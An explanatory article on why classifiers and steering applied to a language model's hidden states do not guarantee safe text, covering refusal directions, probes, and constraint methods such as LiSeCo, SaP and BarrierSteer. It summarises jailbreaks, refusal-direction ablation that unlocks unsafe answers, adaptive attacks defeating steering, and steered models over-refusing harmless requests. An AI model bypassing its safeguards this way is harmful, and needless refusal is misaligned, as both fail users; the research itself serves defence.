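# Latent safety and semantic safety: why constraints on a language model's hidden states may not make its text safe

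## Hidden states, safety classifiers and steering

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies that release LLMs as chat assistants train them to follow instructions but refuse harmful ones. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around this training, so that the model complies with a request it would normally refuse. Examples include presenting the request as part of a role-play and adding a string of odd characters found by a search algorithm.

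Some defences act on the model's internal vectors, its hidden states, rather than on its text. Researchers train a small classifier to distinguish hidden states that go with harmful text from those that go with harmless text. When the classifier flags a state, they stop the model or push the state back towards the harmless side. Whether a person reading the text would judge it safe is a separate question, and the answer depends on what a hidden state is and what happens to it after the classifier has run.

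### From a prompt to the next token

Most current LLMs are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, looks up a vector for each one, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token position has one vector, called its hidden state and written h. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) lists the dimensions of some common open models. Google's Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers and hidden states of 3,584 numbers, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. A 500-token prompt therefore gives Gemma about 21,000 hidden states.

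Each layer changes a hidden state by adding to it twice. Let h(i, l) be the hidden state at position i as it enters layer l. In slightly different notation, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the update as

m(i, l) = h(i, l) + Attn(h(1, l), …, h(i, l))

h(i, l+1) = m(i, l) + MLP(m(i, l))

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small neural network that works on one position at a time. Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. The layer computes a vector called a query for the current position, and vectors called a key and a value for that position and every earlier one. It compares the query with each key, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted sum of the values. Because each layer adds its output to a running total, many papers call the hidden states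 at a position the "residual stream".

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden states of earlier tokens do not change when new tokens arrive. The software stores their keys and values instead of recomputing them. At position 200, each layer uses the keys and values it stored for the previous 199 positions. The whole answer therefore does not have to pass through a single hidden state. If someone edits the current token's vector at layer 20, layers 21 to 42 still use the unedited keys and values stored for all the earlier positions.

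After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into one score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each result by their sum, which gives the probability that each token comes next. The software then picks the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

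### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as its input. The simplest kind is linear:

p = σ(w·h + c)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, c is a single number, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a probe that detects unsafe states, p is the estimated probability that h is unsafe. This estimate is one half where w·h + c = 0, a flat surface that divides the space of hidden states in two. To train the probe, researchers run the LLM on labelled examples, record the hidden states, and adjust w and c until p fits the labels. The LLM's own weights do not change.

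The reason to expect a flat cut to work for something as complicated as harm is the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that neural networks represent many concepts as directions in the space of hidden states, so that simple linear operations can detect or alter them. The idea goes back to 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near that for "queen".

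Saglam and colleagues tested a broad version of it on 11 models. They fed in abstracts of scientific papers from six fields, recorded the hidden state of the last input token at every layer, and looked for a flat surface that separated each pair of fields. Most pairs could be separated perfectly, especially in the later layers. Masking the more specialised vocabulary had little effect on this separation until more than half of the words were eligible for masking, except for computer science and electrical engineering, which became inseparable at the 10% threshold. They left out two fields with fewer than 4,000 abstracts because a flat surface can separate practically any two sets, whatever the labels mean, when there are fewer examples than dimensions. The same caution applies to any probe's reported accuracy.

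Saglam and colleagues found that harmless, harmful and adversarially worded prompts also formed separable clusters in the safety-trained models they examined. They used this to build a guardrail, a small nonlinear probe on the final layer, and report that it classified prompts with 96.7% accuracy. The probe more than halved harmful responses to adversarial prompts that got past text-based defences such as Llama Guard 3-8B, a separate eight-billion-parameter model. However, the probe classifies only the prompt, and it is harder to predict whether the answer will be harmful.

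Methods that use hidden states are appealing largely because they need little extra compute. A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B has 4,097 learned parameters and works on a vector that the LLM has to compute anyway, while a text classifier like Llama Guard has to run a second large model over every token. The probe can also act early. The LLM computes hidden states for the prompt before it starts its answer, and then for each new token, so a developer can stop or redirect an answer long before it is finished.

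### Steering

Steering means changing hidden states during generation in order to change the output. The two simplest forms both need a direction r, a vector as long as h that stands for some concept. Addition moves the hidden state along it:

h' = h + αr

The number α sets the strength. Ablation removes whatever part of the hidden state lies along r:

h' = h − r(rᵀr)⁻¹rᵀh

The product rᵀh measures how far h extends along r, and the factor (rᵀr)⁻¹ corrects for the length of r. If h = (3, 4) and r = (2, 0), addition with α = 1 gives (5, 4). For ablation, rᵀh = 6 and rᵀr = 4, so the formula subtracts 1.5 × (2, 0) and leaves (0, 4). Addition shifts every hidden state by the same amount, whereas ablation changes each state in proportion to its component along r and leaves it unchanged if that component is zero.

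The best-known use of both is the 2024 work by Arditi and colleagues on refusal. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At every layer, and for each formatting token between the user's instruction and the model's reply, they averaged the hidden states of each group and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get a candidate direction. They then used separate validation prompts to pick the one candidate that best switched refusal off when ablated and on when added, with little other change in behaviour.

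It worked on all 13 open models they tried, which ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Ablating the direction at every layer and position made the models stop refusing most of 100 harmful requests and write unsafe answers. Adding the direction at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the benefits of yoga and wrote that yoga could be dangerous.

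Claims like these depend on a judge, meaning a person or classifier that labels finished text as safe or unsafe. Arditi and colleagues searched for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" to detect refusals, and used the classifier Llama Guard 2 to label harmful content. They needed both because an answer can contain none of these phrases and still be incoherent or harmless.

The usual summary figure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of adversarial prompts whose responses a judge labels harmful. Many papers measure it on HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark by Mazeika and colleagues that provides a standard set of harmful requests and a classifier to judge the responses. Readers need to know the model, the attack and the judge to interpret an ASR. For example, in the HarmBench figures that Arditi and colleagues report, Llama 2 7B had an ASR of 0% without any jailbreak and 34.5% under GCG, an attack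 that uses the model's gradients to search for a suffix for each prompt. Qwen 7B's ASR rose from 7% to 79.5%.

### Refusal after the single direction

Later work still finds that steering can control refusal, but the structure behind it is more complicated. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones containing infinitely many directions that can each control refusal, according to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of LLM safety across languages.

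In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of non-compliance, including safety refusals and responses to requests that were beyond the model's abilities or too vague to answer. The directions differed a lot. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and was close to 0 for some pairs.

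Oddly, steering along any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. On a test set of 200 prompts, stronger steering made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mostly changed how they refused, for example by citing policy or asking for missing context. Ablation was more selective. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that called for a refusal on other grounds. So steering along a single direction seems to control refusal well, even though that direction doesn't capture everything refusal involves.

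Steering also doesn't work equally well on every model. Joad and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B with α = 100 and Llama 3 8B with α = 2.5, so a strength chosen for one model is little guide to the right strength for another. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that adding refusal directions generally raised refusal rates, a lot in the Llama models, moderately in Qwen and least in Gemma.

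For a safety classifier, the most important later finding is probably that the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately. According to *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) located the harmfulness signal mainly at the last token of the user's instruction and the refusal signal at the formatting tokens after it. A jailbreak can suppress refusal while leaving the harmfulness signal in place.

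*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) extends this to reasoning models. In OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, the harm direction separated harmful from harmless prompts by about five standard deviations, but it was almost at right angles to the refusal direction (cosine 0.16). The evidence that the harm direction causally affects the model's output is weaker. Adding it flipped 33% of the judgements that Qwen2.5 14B gave in its replies. An apparent effect of 23% on Llama 3.1 8B disappeared in a rerun with matched steering strength and a random direction for comparison. The causal claim therefore rests on one model, and a direction that detects harm very well may have little effect when used for steering.

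### Where the distinction comes from

A fixed push along a refusal direction makes the model refuse harmless requests too. An obvious improvement is to steer only when a classifier flags the hidden state, and only until the classifier scores the state as safe. The classifier then acts as a constraint, and the method tries to keep generation inside the region of states that the classifier scores as safe.

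*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) proves that constraints enforced in latent space, the space of hidden states, also hold for the tokens if the costs and state transitions in the two spaces match by construction. Training a classifier on labelled examples does not guarantee this match, so the proof does not show that staying inside the region keeps the text safe.

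Tran and colleagues (February 2026) drew the distinction in the form used here. Their method, *BarrierSteer*, trains nonlinear classifiers on hidden states and corrects the states that these classifiers flag during generation. They prove a theorem about the region that the classifiers mark as safe, but write that latent safety "is not identical to semantic safety". The guarantee covers the learned constraints on hidden states and does not directly cover the text. They call this mismatch the latent–semantic safety gap and explain that even if a hidden state passes the classifier at one layer, the later layers and the choice of tokens can still produce unsafe text.

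## What latent safety and semantic safety each mean

A classifier on hidden states gives each state a score. Write the score as b(h), with the sign chosen so that positive means safe. The learned safe set is then

C = {h : b(h) ≥ 0}

For the linear probe defined above, b(h) = −(w·h + c), and C is the set of states on one side of a flat surface. Tran and colleagues use small neural networks instead, so the surface can be curved. When they train several functions, a state has to pass all of them.

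An answer has latent safety if every hidden state that the system checks lies in C. The system usually checks one state per token, at one chosen layer. Anyone with access to the model can confirm latent safety by computing b at each token, without reading the answer.

Semantic safety depends on the finished text and its context. "Yes, you can double that" is harmless after a question about the garlic in a recipe, but could kill someone after a question about a dose of paracetamol. Researchers can rarely pay people to read every answer, so they mostly use a classifier to estimate semantic safety, and its estimate can be wrong.

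### The set one would want

To compare the two kinds of safety, it helps to express semantic safety as a set of hidden states as well. Let a situation s be everything that affects what the model writes next: the prompt, the text so far, and any edits that steering has made along the way. Let E(s) be the hidden state that the system checks in that situation. Let R(s) be the probability that the finished text will be unsafe by human judgement if the model carries on from s. For some small tolerance τ, say one in ten thousand, the set one would want is

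W(τ) = {h : R(s) ≤ τ for every situation s with E(s) = h}

Because of the word "every", W(τ) has to leave out any hidden state h that can arise in both a harmless situation and a dangerous one. A classifier given only h cannot distinguish the two.

The definition includes steering edits because they can lead to states that no prompt can produce. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering by adding a vector does this with probability one. Prompts are countable, so they lead to only countably many states in a continuous space, and shifting one of these states by a vector almost never lands on another. If situations were only prompts, no situation would lead to a steered state, so the state would belong to W(τ) by default, whatever the model went on to write.

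The theorem concerns only exact matches, so it leaves open whether a steered state could be very close to a natural one. Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts on three open-weight models, and the closest candidates they found were still far from the steered states.

C and W(τ) can differ in two ways. A state can be in C but not in W(τ), in which case it passes the classifier even though the risk of unsafe text is too high. Or it can be in W(τ) but not in C, in which case the classifier flags a harmless answer and the system refuses to give it or makes it worse.

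Tran and colleagues' results for Qwen2 1.5B illustrate the false alarms. On XSTest, a benchmark of harmless prompts that tests for over-refusal, the model refused 27.6% of requests without steering and 76.9% at the strongest setting. Their method corrects a hidden state only when the learned constraint requires it, so harmless requests were evidently triggering corrections.

Moving the boundary of C tends to reduce one kind of error and increase the other. *Keep It CALM* (2026) describes the same problem in image generators that remove a fixed "unsafe" subspace from the encoded prompt. The subspace must capture unsafe content beyond the examples used to find it (coverage), and removing it must leave harmless content intact (selectivity). Pooling examples into one subspace gave too little coverage, and removing more of the space reduced selectivity.

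### The conditional failure rate

Nobody can list the members of W(τ), but it is possible to count how often answers pass the classifier and turn out to be unsafe anyway. The conditional failure rate is

CFR = P(text is unsafe | b(h) ≥ 0 at every checked token)

The CFR differs from the attack success rate (ASR). Tran and colleagues report that with their steering on, an adaptive attack still succeeded against Gemma 2 9B in 53% of cases on average, though results varied widely between runs. The hidden states may have been inside C while the text was harmful, which would be a latent–semantic gap. Or the method, which makes at most one correction per token, may have failed to get the states into C. The ASR includes both kinds of failure, while the CFR includes only the first.

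Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 69 are unsafe. In 900 answers every checked state passes, and 9 of those are unsafe. The overall rate of unsafe answers is 6.9%, but the CFR is 9/900, or 1%. (The classifier's miss rate is a third number: it let through 9 of the 69 unsafe answers, or 13%.)

The CFR also gives a test of whether C lies inside W(τ). If it does, then once the first checked state passes, the chance of an unsafe text is at most τ. So at most a fraction τ of all answers can be unsafe and also pass at every token. Dividing by a, the share of answers that pass throughout, gives

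CFR ≤ τ/a

In the example, a = 0.9, so with τ = 0.1% the CFR could be at most about 0.11% if every state in C were in W(τ). Sampling error aside, the measured 1% would be evidence that C contains states outside W(τ). A low CFR would not show that C has no such states, because the test prompts may have missed them.

The CFR depends heavily on the mix of prompts. For example, a classifier might pass 10% of unsafe answers and 95% of harmless ones. If half of the answers are unsafe before filtering, the CFR is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.475), or 9.5%. If 1% are unsafe, it is about 0.1%. A CFR measured on ordinary traffic therefore can't be compared with one measured on jailbreaks. Reports of a CFR should also give the share of answers that passed, since a classifier can get a very low CFR by passing almost nothing.

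### A condition from control theory

Control engineers have a similar problem when a machine's full state is too large to analyse. In *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025) compress the full state x into a shorter vector z = E(x), design a controller for z, and ask when a safety proof about z also holds for the real machine.

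They start from S_x, the set of full states that are safe. Its complement S_xᶜ contains all the unsafe ones. The latent safe set is

S_z = (E(S_xᶜ))ᶜ

S_z is the set of compressed states z that no unsafe state of the machine maps to. If the machine is in state x in the original space and E(x) lies in S_z, then x must be safe, because E maps every unsafe state outside S_z.

In one of their examples, two cars must stay at least 4.5 apart. The full state has six numbers, a two-dimensional position and a heading for each car. The encoder reduces these to three, the two-dimensional position of one car relative to the other and the heading of the car under control. The distance between the cars depends only on their relative position, so the compression loses nothing that matters for safety, and S_z is exactly the set of compressed states in which the cars are at least 4.5 apart.

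How much safety one can certify from z depends on what the encoder discards. Suppose the encoder kept only the east–west gap. Two cars with an east–west gap of zero might be about to collide, or one might be far north of the other. S_z would have to exclude both cases and keep only states with an east–west gap of at least 4.5, so it would still be safe but would rule out many harmless positions. If the encoder kept only the heading, every compressed state would be compatible with a collision, and S_z would be empty.

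To keep the machine safe over time, the compressed model must also predict how the machine moves. In the car example, an unmodelled disturbance of up to 1 can push the cars together. To compensate, Lutkus and colleagues add a margin that depends on the size of the model's error, and have the controller aim for a distance of 5 instead of 4.5.

The definition of S_z applies directly to language models if we replace the machine's state with the situation s and call s safe when R(s) ≤ τ. S_z is then the same set as W(τ). A classifier's C must lie inside this set, which means that no situation with a risk above τ may lead to a state that the classifier passes.

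Training doesn't enforce this, because it only adjusts b to reduce the total penalty on a finite sample of labelled states. That total can be low while a few unsafe states in the sample remain inside C, and even a perfect fit doesn't show what happens outside the sample. Lutkus and colleagues assume that the region certified by their barrier function lies inside S_z, and they note that learned functions of this sort are "not guaranteed to be valid by construction" and need separate verification.

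Verification is difficult even for small systems. In another example, Lutkus and colleagues balance a pole on a moving cart and compress the four numbers that describe the system's state to two. They check the conditions for their stability theorem on a numerical grid and acknowledge that this is not a rigorous proof. A grid with ten points per axis would need 10^3584 points to cover the hidden states of Gemma 2 9B. There is also no formula for R(s), because it depends on what people would think of text the model has not yet written.

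Guarantees are much easier to get when someone can write down the safe set. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) proves, for image and robot models, that the final sample always lands in a specified set. The theorem holds for whatever set the user specifies, even one that poorly matches what people mean by safe. In one test, the constraint was that the bottom third of a bedroom picture should be dark, and every image generated with the paper's method satisfied it. An older method, which projects the image onto the constraint at every step, also satisfied it, but the result looked like a picture with black tape across the bottom.

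### One hidden state does not fix the next token

In W(τ), the same hidden state can occur in situations with different risks. The architecture of a transformer makes this possible. As given earlier, a layer first computes

m(i, l) = h(i, l) + Attn(h(1, l), …, h(i, l))

Changing an earlier state can change the probability the model gives the next token, even if the checked state h(i, l) stays fixed. The attention term changes, which changes m(i, l) and the input to every later layer.

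In a toy version with two positions, each hidden state is a single number, and attention adds the average of the two states to the current one. If the current state is 2 and the earlier state is 0, attention adds 1 and the result is 3. If the earlier state is 4 instead, attention adds 3 and the result is 5. A model that writes "no" for results below 4 and "yes" for results above 4 would give opposite answers from the same checked state.

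The last layer is an exception because no layer follows it. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) note in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that the final state at the last position alone determines the next-token probabilities. This holds for only one token, because the model uses the keys and values stored for the whole text to predict the token after that.

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that different prompts almost surely produce different last-token hidden states, and they found no two prompts with the same state in billions of comparisons on six models. In an unedited model, this state therefore identifies its prompt, and the prompt determines the next-token distribution. This seems to imply that a single vector does contain all the information a classifier could need.

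This is true in principle, but it probably doesn't help a small classifier much. A difference large enough to tell two prompts apart may be far too small for a probe to use in judging risk. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm recovers the prompt exactly, but it needs the hidden states at every position, and they leave efficient recovery from only the final state to future work. The theorem also doesn't cover quantization, the rounding of a model's numbers to save memory. Steering breaks the link between state and prompt because the edited vector is used alongside stored keys and values that came from the original text.

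### Zero risk is impossible under unrestricted sampling

The tolerance τ must be above zero because softmax gives every token a positive probability. It exponentiates the model's scores, and the exponential of any finite number is positive. A passage's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too. If the length limit allows any harmful passage, R(s) is therefore greater than zero in every situation, and W(0) is empty except for states that no situation can produce.

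This matters less in practice than it sounds. If a harmful passage has 50 tokens and each has a probability of one in a thousand, the whole passage has a probability of 10^−150 and will effectively never be sampled. But a guarantee for freely sampled text still needs a positive τ. Decoding methods that rule out some tokens can give a stronger guarantee. Greedy decoding gives every token but one a probability of zero, and a search procedure can reject any continuation that breaks a rule.

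### The case for constraining the complete state

Someone who believes in latent constraints could reply that all these difficulties come from looking at too little. The complete internal state consists of the keys and values at every layer for every position so far, plus the current output state. Once it is known, the only remaining randomness is in which tokens the sampler draws. It therefore fixes the probabilities for the next token, and by the same reasoning for every continuation. R is then a function of the complete state x, and the constraint

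b(x) = τ − R(x)

is nonnegative exactly when the risk is at most τ. If the system started in this set and never left it, the text would be as safe as anyone asked for.

This argument is correct. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh et al., 2025) relies on the same idea in the proof mentioned earlier, where the state includes all the stored keys and values. Safety in its theorem means that the total cost assigned by a given cost function stays within a fixed budget. The theorem does not address whether people would agree with the cost function.

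The argument shows that a sufficient constraint exists but gives no way to find one. The prompt and the text so far also fix the distribution of continuations in an unedited model, so a perfect classifier on the text would do just as well. A perfect constraint or classifier would have to predict how people will judge an answer that isn't finished. The complete state is also very large. For a 500-token prompt, Gemma 2 9B computes about 75 million numbers across all its hidden states, while a typical probe uses a single vector of 3,584.

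Checking a state at every token doesn't close this gap, because the usual method applies the same function b to each vector separately. In the toy example, the states 0, 2 and 4 could each pass, but the answer depends on which of them occur together, and no test of one vector at a time can detect that.

### Five premises

Inferring "the text is safe" from "every state passed" requires five premises. A method can be useful even if some of them hold only roughly, because reducing harmful answers is worthwhile without a guarantee. But a claim that latent safety ensures semantic safety needs all five.

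1. The labels match human judgement. The classifier learns from labels, so it inherits their mistakes. *Neuro-Symbolic Generative Diffusion Models for Physically Grounded, Robust, and Safe Generation* (2025) reports perfect constraint satisfaction for toxicity at every threshold tested. Toxicity has no explicit formula, however, so the method relies on a surrogate model trained to score it. People might rate some of the same sentences differently.

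2. The classifier is right on new states. These include states from topics and phrasings that were missing from the training data. They also include the states that steering creates, which no prompt would have produced.

3. Steering changes the text as well as the score. An edit might raise b(h) above zero by moving the state in a direction that hardly affects the later layers. A system that stops the answer when the classifier flags a state can do without this premise.

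4. Safe steps make a safe whole. If C really lay inside W(τ), this would follow automatically, because R(s) takes in the entire rest of the text. A trained classifier comes with no such assurance, and an answer might be harmful only because of how its parts fit together.

5. All this survives a search for exceptions. The other premises could hold for 99.9% of ordinary prompts and still fail an attacker who tries thousands of prompts and keeps the one that works. A conditional failure rate measured on a fixed set of prompts is an average over that set, and an attacker is free to look for prompts where the rate is far higher.

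## How constraint methods work and what their theorems prove

A safe set C determines only which hidden states a system flags. The methods in this section edit a flagged state and let the model continue generating text. The obvious edit is the smallest one that brings the state back into C, since the smallest change should disturb the text least. When the boundary of C is flat, this edit has a short formula.

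### One flat boundary at each layer

Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso (2024), in *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, apply this formula at every layer of the model. Their method, LiSeCo (Linear Semantic Control), starts with a linear probe for each layer that separates toxic comments from nontoxic ones. The probe has one list of weights for nontoxic text and another for toxic text. If w is the first list minus the second, the toxicity score of a hidden state x is

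t(x) = 1/(1 + e^(w·x))

A larger w·x means a less toxic state, which is the opposite of the sign convention for the probes described earlier. The user chooses a limit p on the score. Solving t(x) ≤ p gives w·x ≥ log(1/p − 1), and when a state misses this target LiSeCo adds

θ = w (log(1/p − 1) − w·x)/(w·w)

The bracket is the amount by which w·x falls short. Dividing by w·w and multiplying by w turns this amount into the shortest vector that makes up the difference.

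For example, suppose hidden states have only two entries, with w = (3, 4), x = (−1, 0.5) and p = 0.1. Then w·x = −3 + 2 = −1, and the toxicity score is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. A score of 0.1 requires w·x = log 9, or about 2.20, so the shortfall is 3.20. Since w·w = 25, the correction is 0.128 × (3, 4), or about (0.38, 0.51). The corrected state is (−0.62, 1.01) and its score is 0.10. Any shorter correction would leave the score above 0.1.

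An edit at one layer changes what all the later layers compute, so Cheng and colleagues first posed the problem of choosing the edits at all layers together to minimize their total size. That problem has no closed-form solution, and solving it numerically would mean running gradients back through the model during generation. They therefore solve for each layer separately. The total edit may be larger than necessary, but the constraint still holds because LiSeCo checks each layer's output after all the earlier edits have taken effect and ensures that the state passed to the next layer has a score of at most p.

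After a single edit, this is exactly true of the running model, apart from rounding. None of the more complex methods below has a theorem that applies as directly to the system people would use.

The weak point of LiSeCo's guarantee is the probe's score. Cheng and colleagues describe the output as "guaranteed (in probability)" to stay in the allowed region, but that score is the only probability involved, because the same x always leads to the same edit. For p = 0.1 to mean that at most 10% of the texts are toxic, the probe would have to be calibrated, so that about 10% of the states with a score of 0.1 lead to toxic text. LiSeCo gives every state it corrects a score of exactly p, so the probe would have to be calibrated on these artificial states as well as on ordinary text.

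The LiSeCo experiments used Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, whose probes averaged 86% to 90% accuracy on held-out comments. Each model continued fragments of web text for up to 50 tokens. The main results concern fragments that had led the uncontrolled model to write something toxic, 25 for Llama and 37 for each of the others. With LiSeCo on, the probe scores stayed below p, as guaranteed.

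A separate toxicity classifier, trained on Twitter posts, then rated the finished text. Lowering p reduced the share of toxic continuations, and with p = 0.01 LiSeCo did about as well on Llama as instruction tuning, which requires much more training. But the toxic share stayed within p only for Mistral. The rank correlation between the probe's score and the external rating was 0.38 for Mistral, 0.20 for Llama and 0.06 for Pythia. The Pythia correlation was not statistically significant, so the score that LiSeCo limited on that model was almost unrelated to the rating of the text.

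One toxic continuation out of 25 is already 4%, so samples this small provide little evidence about a limit of 1%. The external classifier also only approximates human judgement. Still, the ordering is what one would expect if the quality of the probe determines how well the method works, and Cheng and colleagues draw this conclusion. In blind ratings, the researchers found the edited text fairly natural, whereas adding a fixed steering vector often made the model repeat the same syllables.

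### Several boundaries and an approximate correction

Harm comes in many kinds, and a single flat cut may not fit them all. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, use many cuts at once. Their method, SaP (Safety Polytope), treats a hidden state as safe if

φ_k·f(h) ≤ ξ_k for every k from 1 to K

Each k stands for one flat constraint, with learned weights φ_k and a learned threshold ξ_k. The region where all the constraints hold is a polytope, a shape with flat faces called facets.

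The concept encoder f multiplies h by a learned matrix and replaces negative results with zero (ReLU), which gives 16,384 features. During training, a penalty keeps most of these features small so that each facet responds to a narrower range of content. Without the encoder, one facet was strongly associated with eight of the 14 harm categories in a test dataset. With the encoder, facets were more often strongly associated with a single category. One facet responded most to words about kidnapping and another to words about bullying, although the training texts were labeled only as safe or unsafe.

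The encoder also changes the shape of the safe set. Suppose h is a single number with two features, ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). Their sum is the absolute value of h, so the linear constraint −ReLU(h) − ReLU(−h) ≤ −1 holds when h is at least 1 or at most −1. A single polytope in feature space therefore corresponds to two separate regions of hidden-state space. Tran and colleagues describe SaP as limited to linear boundaries, which is accurate in feature space, but the boundary can bend in hidden-state space.

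SaP's training loss penalizes a state labeled safe for each constraint it doesn't satisfy by some margin. A state labeled unsafe has to violate only one constraint, which the training procedure assigns to it. This is usually the constraint the state violates most, but a heuristic reassigns some examples so that a few constraints don't get all the unsafe ones. Even so, Chen and colleagues found that many constraints were rarely used.

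The idea for the polytope comes from Lindner and colleagues (2024), who proved a safety guarantee for agents that have to keep their expected costs within a budget. Nobody has written the costs down, but there are examples of safe behaviour. If expected cost is a linear function of the agent's average features, any mixture of safe behaviours is also safe, so the convex hull of the safe examples, which is the set of all their mixtures, contains only safe behaviour.

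Computing the faces of this region is infeasible for a language model's hidden states. The standard algorithm takes time proportional to N^(d/2) for N examples in d dimensions, and the hidden states of Llama 2 7B have 4,096 dimensions, so the exponent would be 2,048. Chen and colleagues instead train a classifier with flat faces, which is practical but loses the guarantee, because a classifier's safe region can extend far beyond any safe example. Lindner's result also concerns averages over a whole course of behaviour, while SaP tests one hidden state at a time.

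Chen and colleagues don't claim a safety theorem for SaP. They cite existing bounds on how many examples it takes to learn a polytope, but note that these bounds depend on strong assumptions that are hard to check in practice.

SaP's enforcement is also approximate. At each token, SaP searches for the layer-20 state closest to the original that satisfies all the constraints, where distance is the sum of the absolute changes in all entries. The encoder rules out a simple formula like LiSeCo's, so SaP takes 100 gradient steps on a loss that adds the size of the edit to a weighted penalty for each violated constraint.

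A penalty of this kind can be too weak to move a state into the polytope. For Ministral 8B, the weight on violations is 0.25. Suppose that a state violates one constraint, and that each unit of movement reduces the violation by 1. Moving one unit then adds 1 to the loss and removes only 0.25, so the loss is lowest if the state stays where it is, outside the polytope. The state would move if each unit of movement reduced the violation by more than 4. Whether SaP satisfies its own constraints therefore depends on the learned weights and the penalty settings, and researchers have to measure it.

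The edits can also damage a model's output. A second weight in the loss favors states further inside the polytope, and Chen and colleagues set it to zero for Ministral 8B but 5,000 for Qwen2 1.5B. They report that SaP made Ministral's output incoherent under many attacks. Incoherent text is usually harmless, so a method can lower the attack success rate just by breaking the model's output.

### Turning the classifier into a barrier function

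BarrierSteer, the method of Tran and colleagues, goes back to a formula for the correction, although its boundaries are curved. By default it trains four small neural networks, b_1 to b_4, on hidden states from layer 20, and a state has to pass all four. The penalties for one hidden state are

safe label: max(0, −b_1(h)) + … + max(0, −b_4(h))

unsafe label: max(0, min b_k(h) + m)

Here m is a small margin, and a further weight sets how much the unsafe examples count. Take a state with scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.2, and let m = 0.1. If the state is labelled safe, the penalty is 0.2, because the last score is that far below zero. If it is labelled unsafe, the penalty is zero, because the last score is below zero by more than the margin. Both terms concern only which side of the boundary labelled states fall on, not what the model does next.

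#### The barrier condition

To steer with these networks, Tran and colleagues borrow the barrier function from control theory. Suppose that h moves continuously and b(h) is its safety score. The barrier condition is

db/dt ≥ −αb

With b = 2 and α = 0.01, the score may fall by at most 0.02 per unit of time. The allowed rate shrinks as the state nears the boundary, so a state that starts inside the safe set can't leave it. With b = −2, the same rule requires the score to rise by at least 0.02 per unit of time, which moves the unsafe state back toward the safe set.

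If the state moves with velocity u, then db/dt is ∇b·u, where the gradient ∇b points in the direction in which b rises fastest. The condition becomes ∇b·u + αb ≥ 0, which is linear in u even if the boundary is curved.

BarrierSteer counts tokens as time. It takes the difference between successive hidden states, v = h_t − h_(t−1), as the velocity the model would have had without steering. When one of the networks flags h_t, the method finds the velocity closest to v that meets the condition. With one merged score B, the answer is

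u = v + ∇B max(0, −(∇B·v + αB))/(∇B·∇B)

The steered state is h'_t = h_(t−1) + u. The correction u has the same form as LiSeCo's. It points straight up the gradient and is just long enough to meet a linear condition. On Qwen2 1.5B, the correction took 2.4 milliseconds per steered token, compared with 191 milliseconds for SaP, which used 100 gradient steps.

#### Merging several constraints

The closed-form solution handles at most two constraints. The minimum of all the scores would be one constraint, but it has sharp corners where the gradient jumps. Tran and colleagues replace it with a smooth function called log-sum-exp:

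B(h) = −(1/κ) log(e^(−κb_1(h)) + … + e^(−κb_K(h)))

B is never larger than the smallest score, so if B is at least zero, every individual constraint holds. But B can be negative even when they all hold. With scores of 0.5 and 0.2, both constraints hold, and B is 0.20 for κ = 100 but −0.35 for κ = 1, so the merged constraint fails when κ = 1.

B can be lower than the smallest score by up to log(K)/κ. With four networks and κ = 100, as in the main experiments, this difference is at most about 0.01 and hardly matters. But in another experiment, Tran and colleagues merged 14 networks, each trained on one category of harm, and used κ = 0.01 because it worked better. B is then nonnegative only if the 14 scores average at least log(14)/0.01, or about 264. Raising a safe state's scores above zero does not reduce the training loss, so scores in the hundreds seem unlikely.

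If the scores are much smaller, practically every state is outside the merged safe set, and every correction is directed toward a region that the model never reaches. The method still cut the share of harmful answers from 22.8% to 0.9% at this setting, but probably not by keeping states inside the set described by the theorem.

#### What Theorem 1 proves

The theorem needs two assumptions. The scores must be smooth, which holds by design. The hidden state must also move, over one step, roughly as the model of constant velocity predicts. Under these assumptions, a state with B ≥ 0 stays in the merged safe set. For a state outside it, let V = −B be the size of the violation. The proof shows that after one update

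V(h') ≤ e^(−α) V(h)

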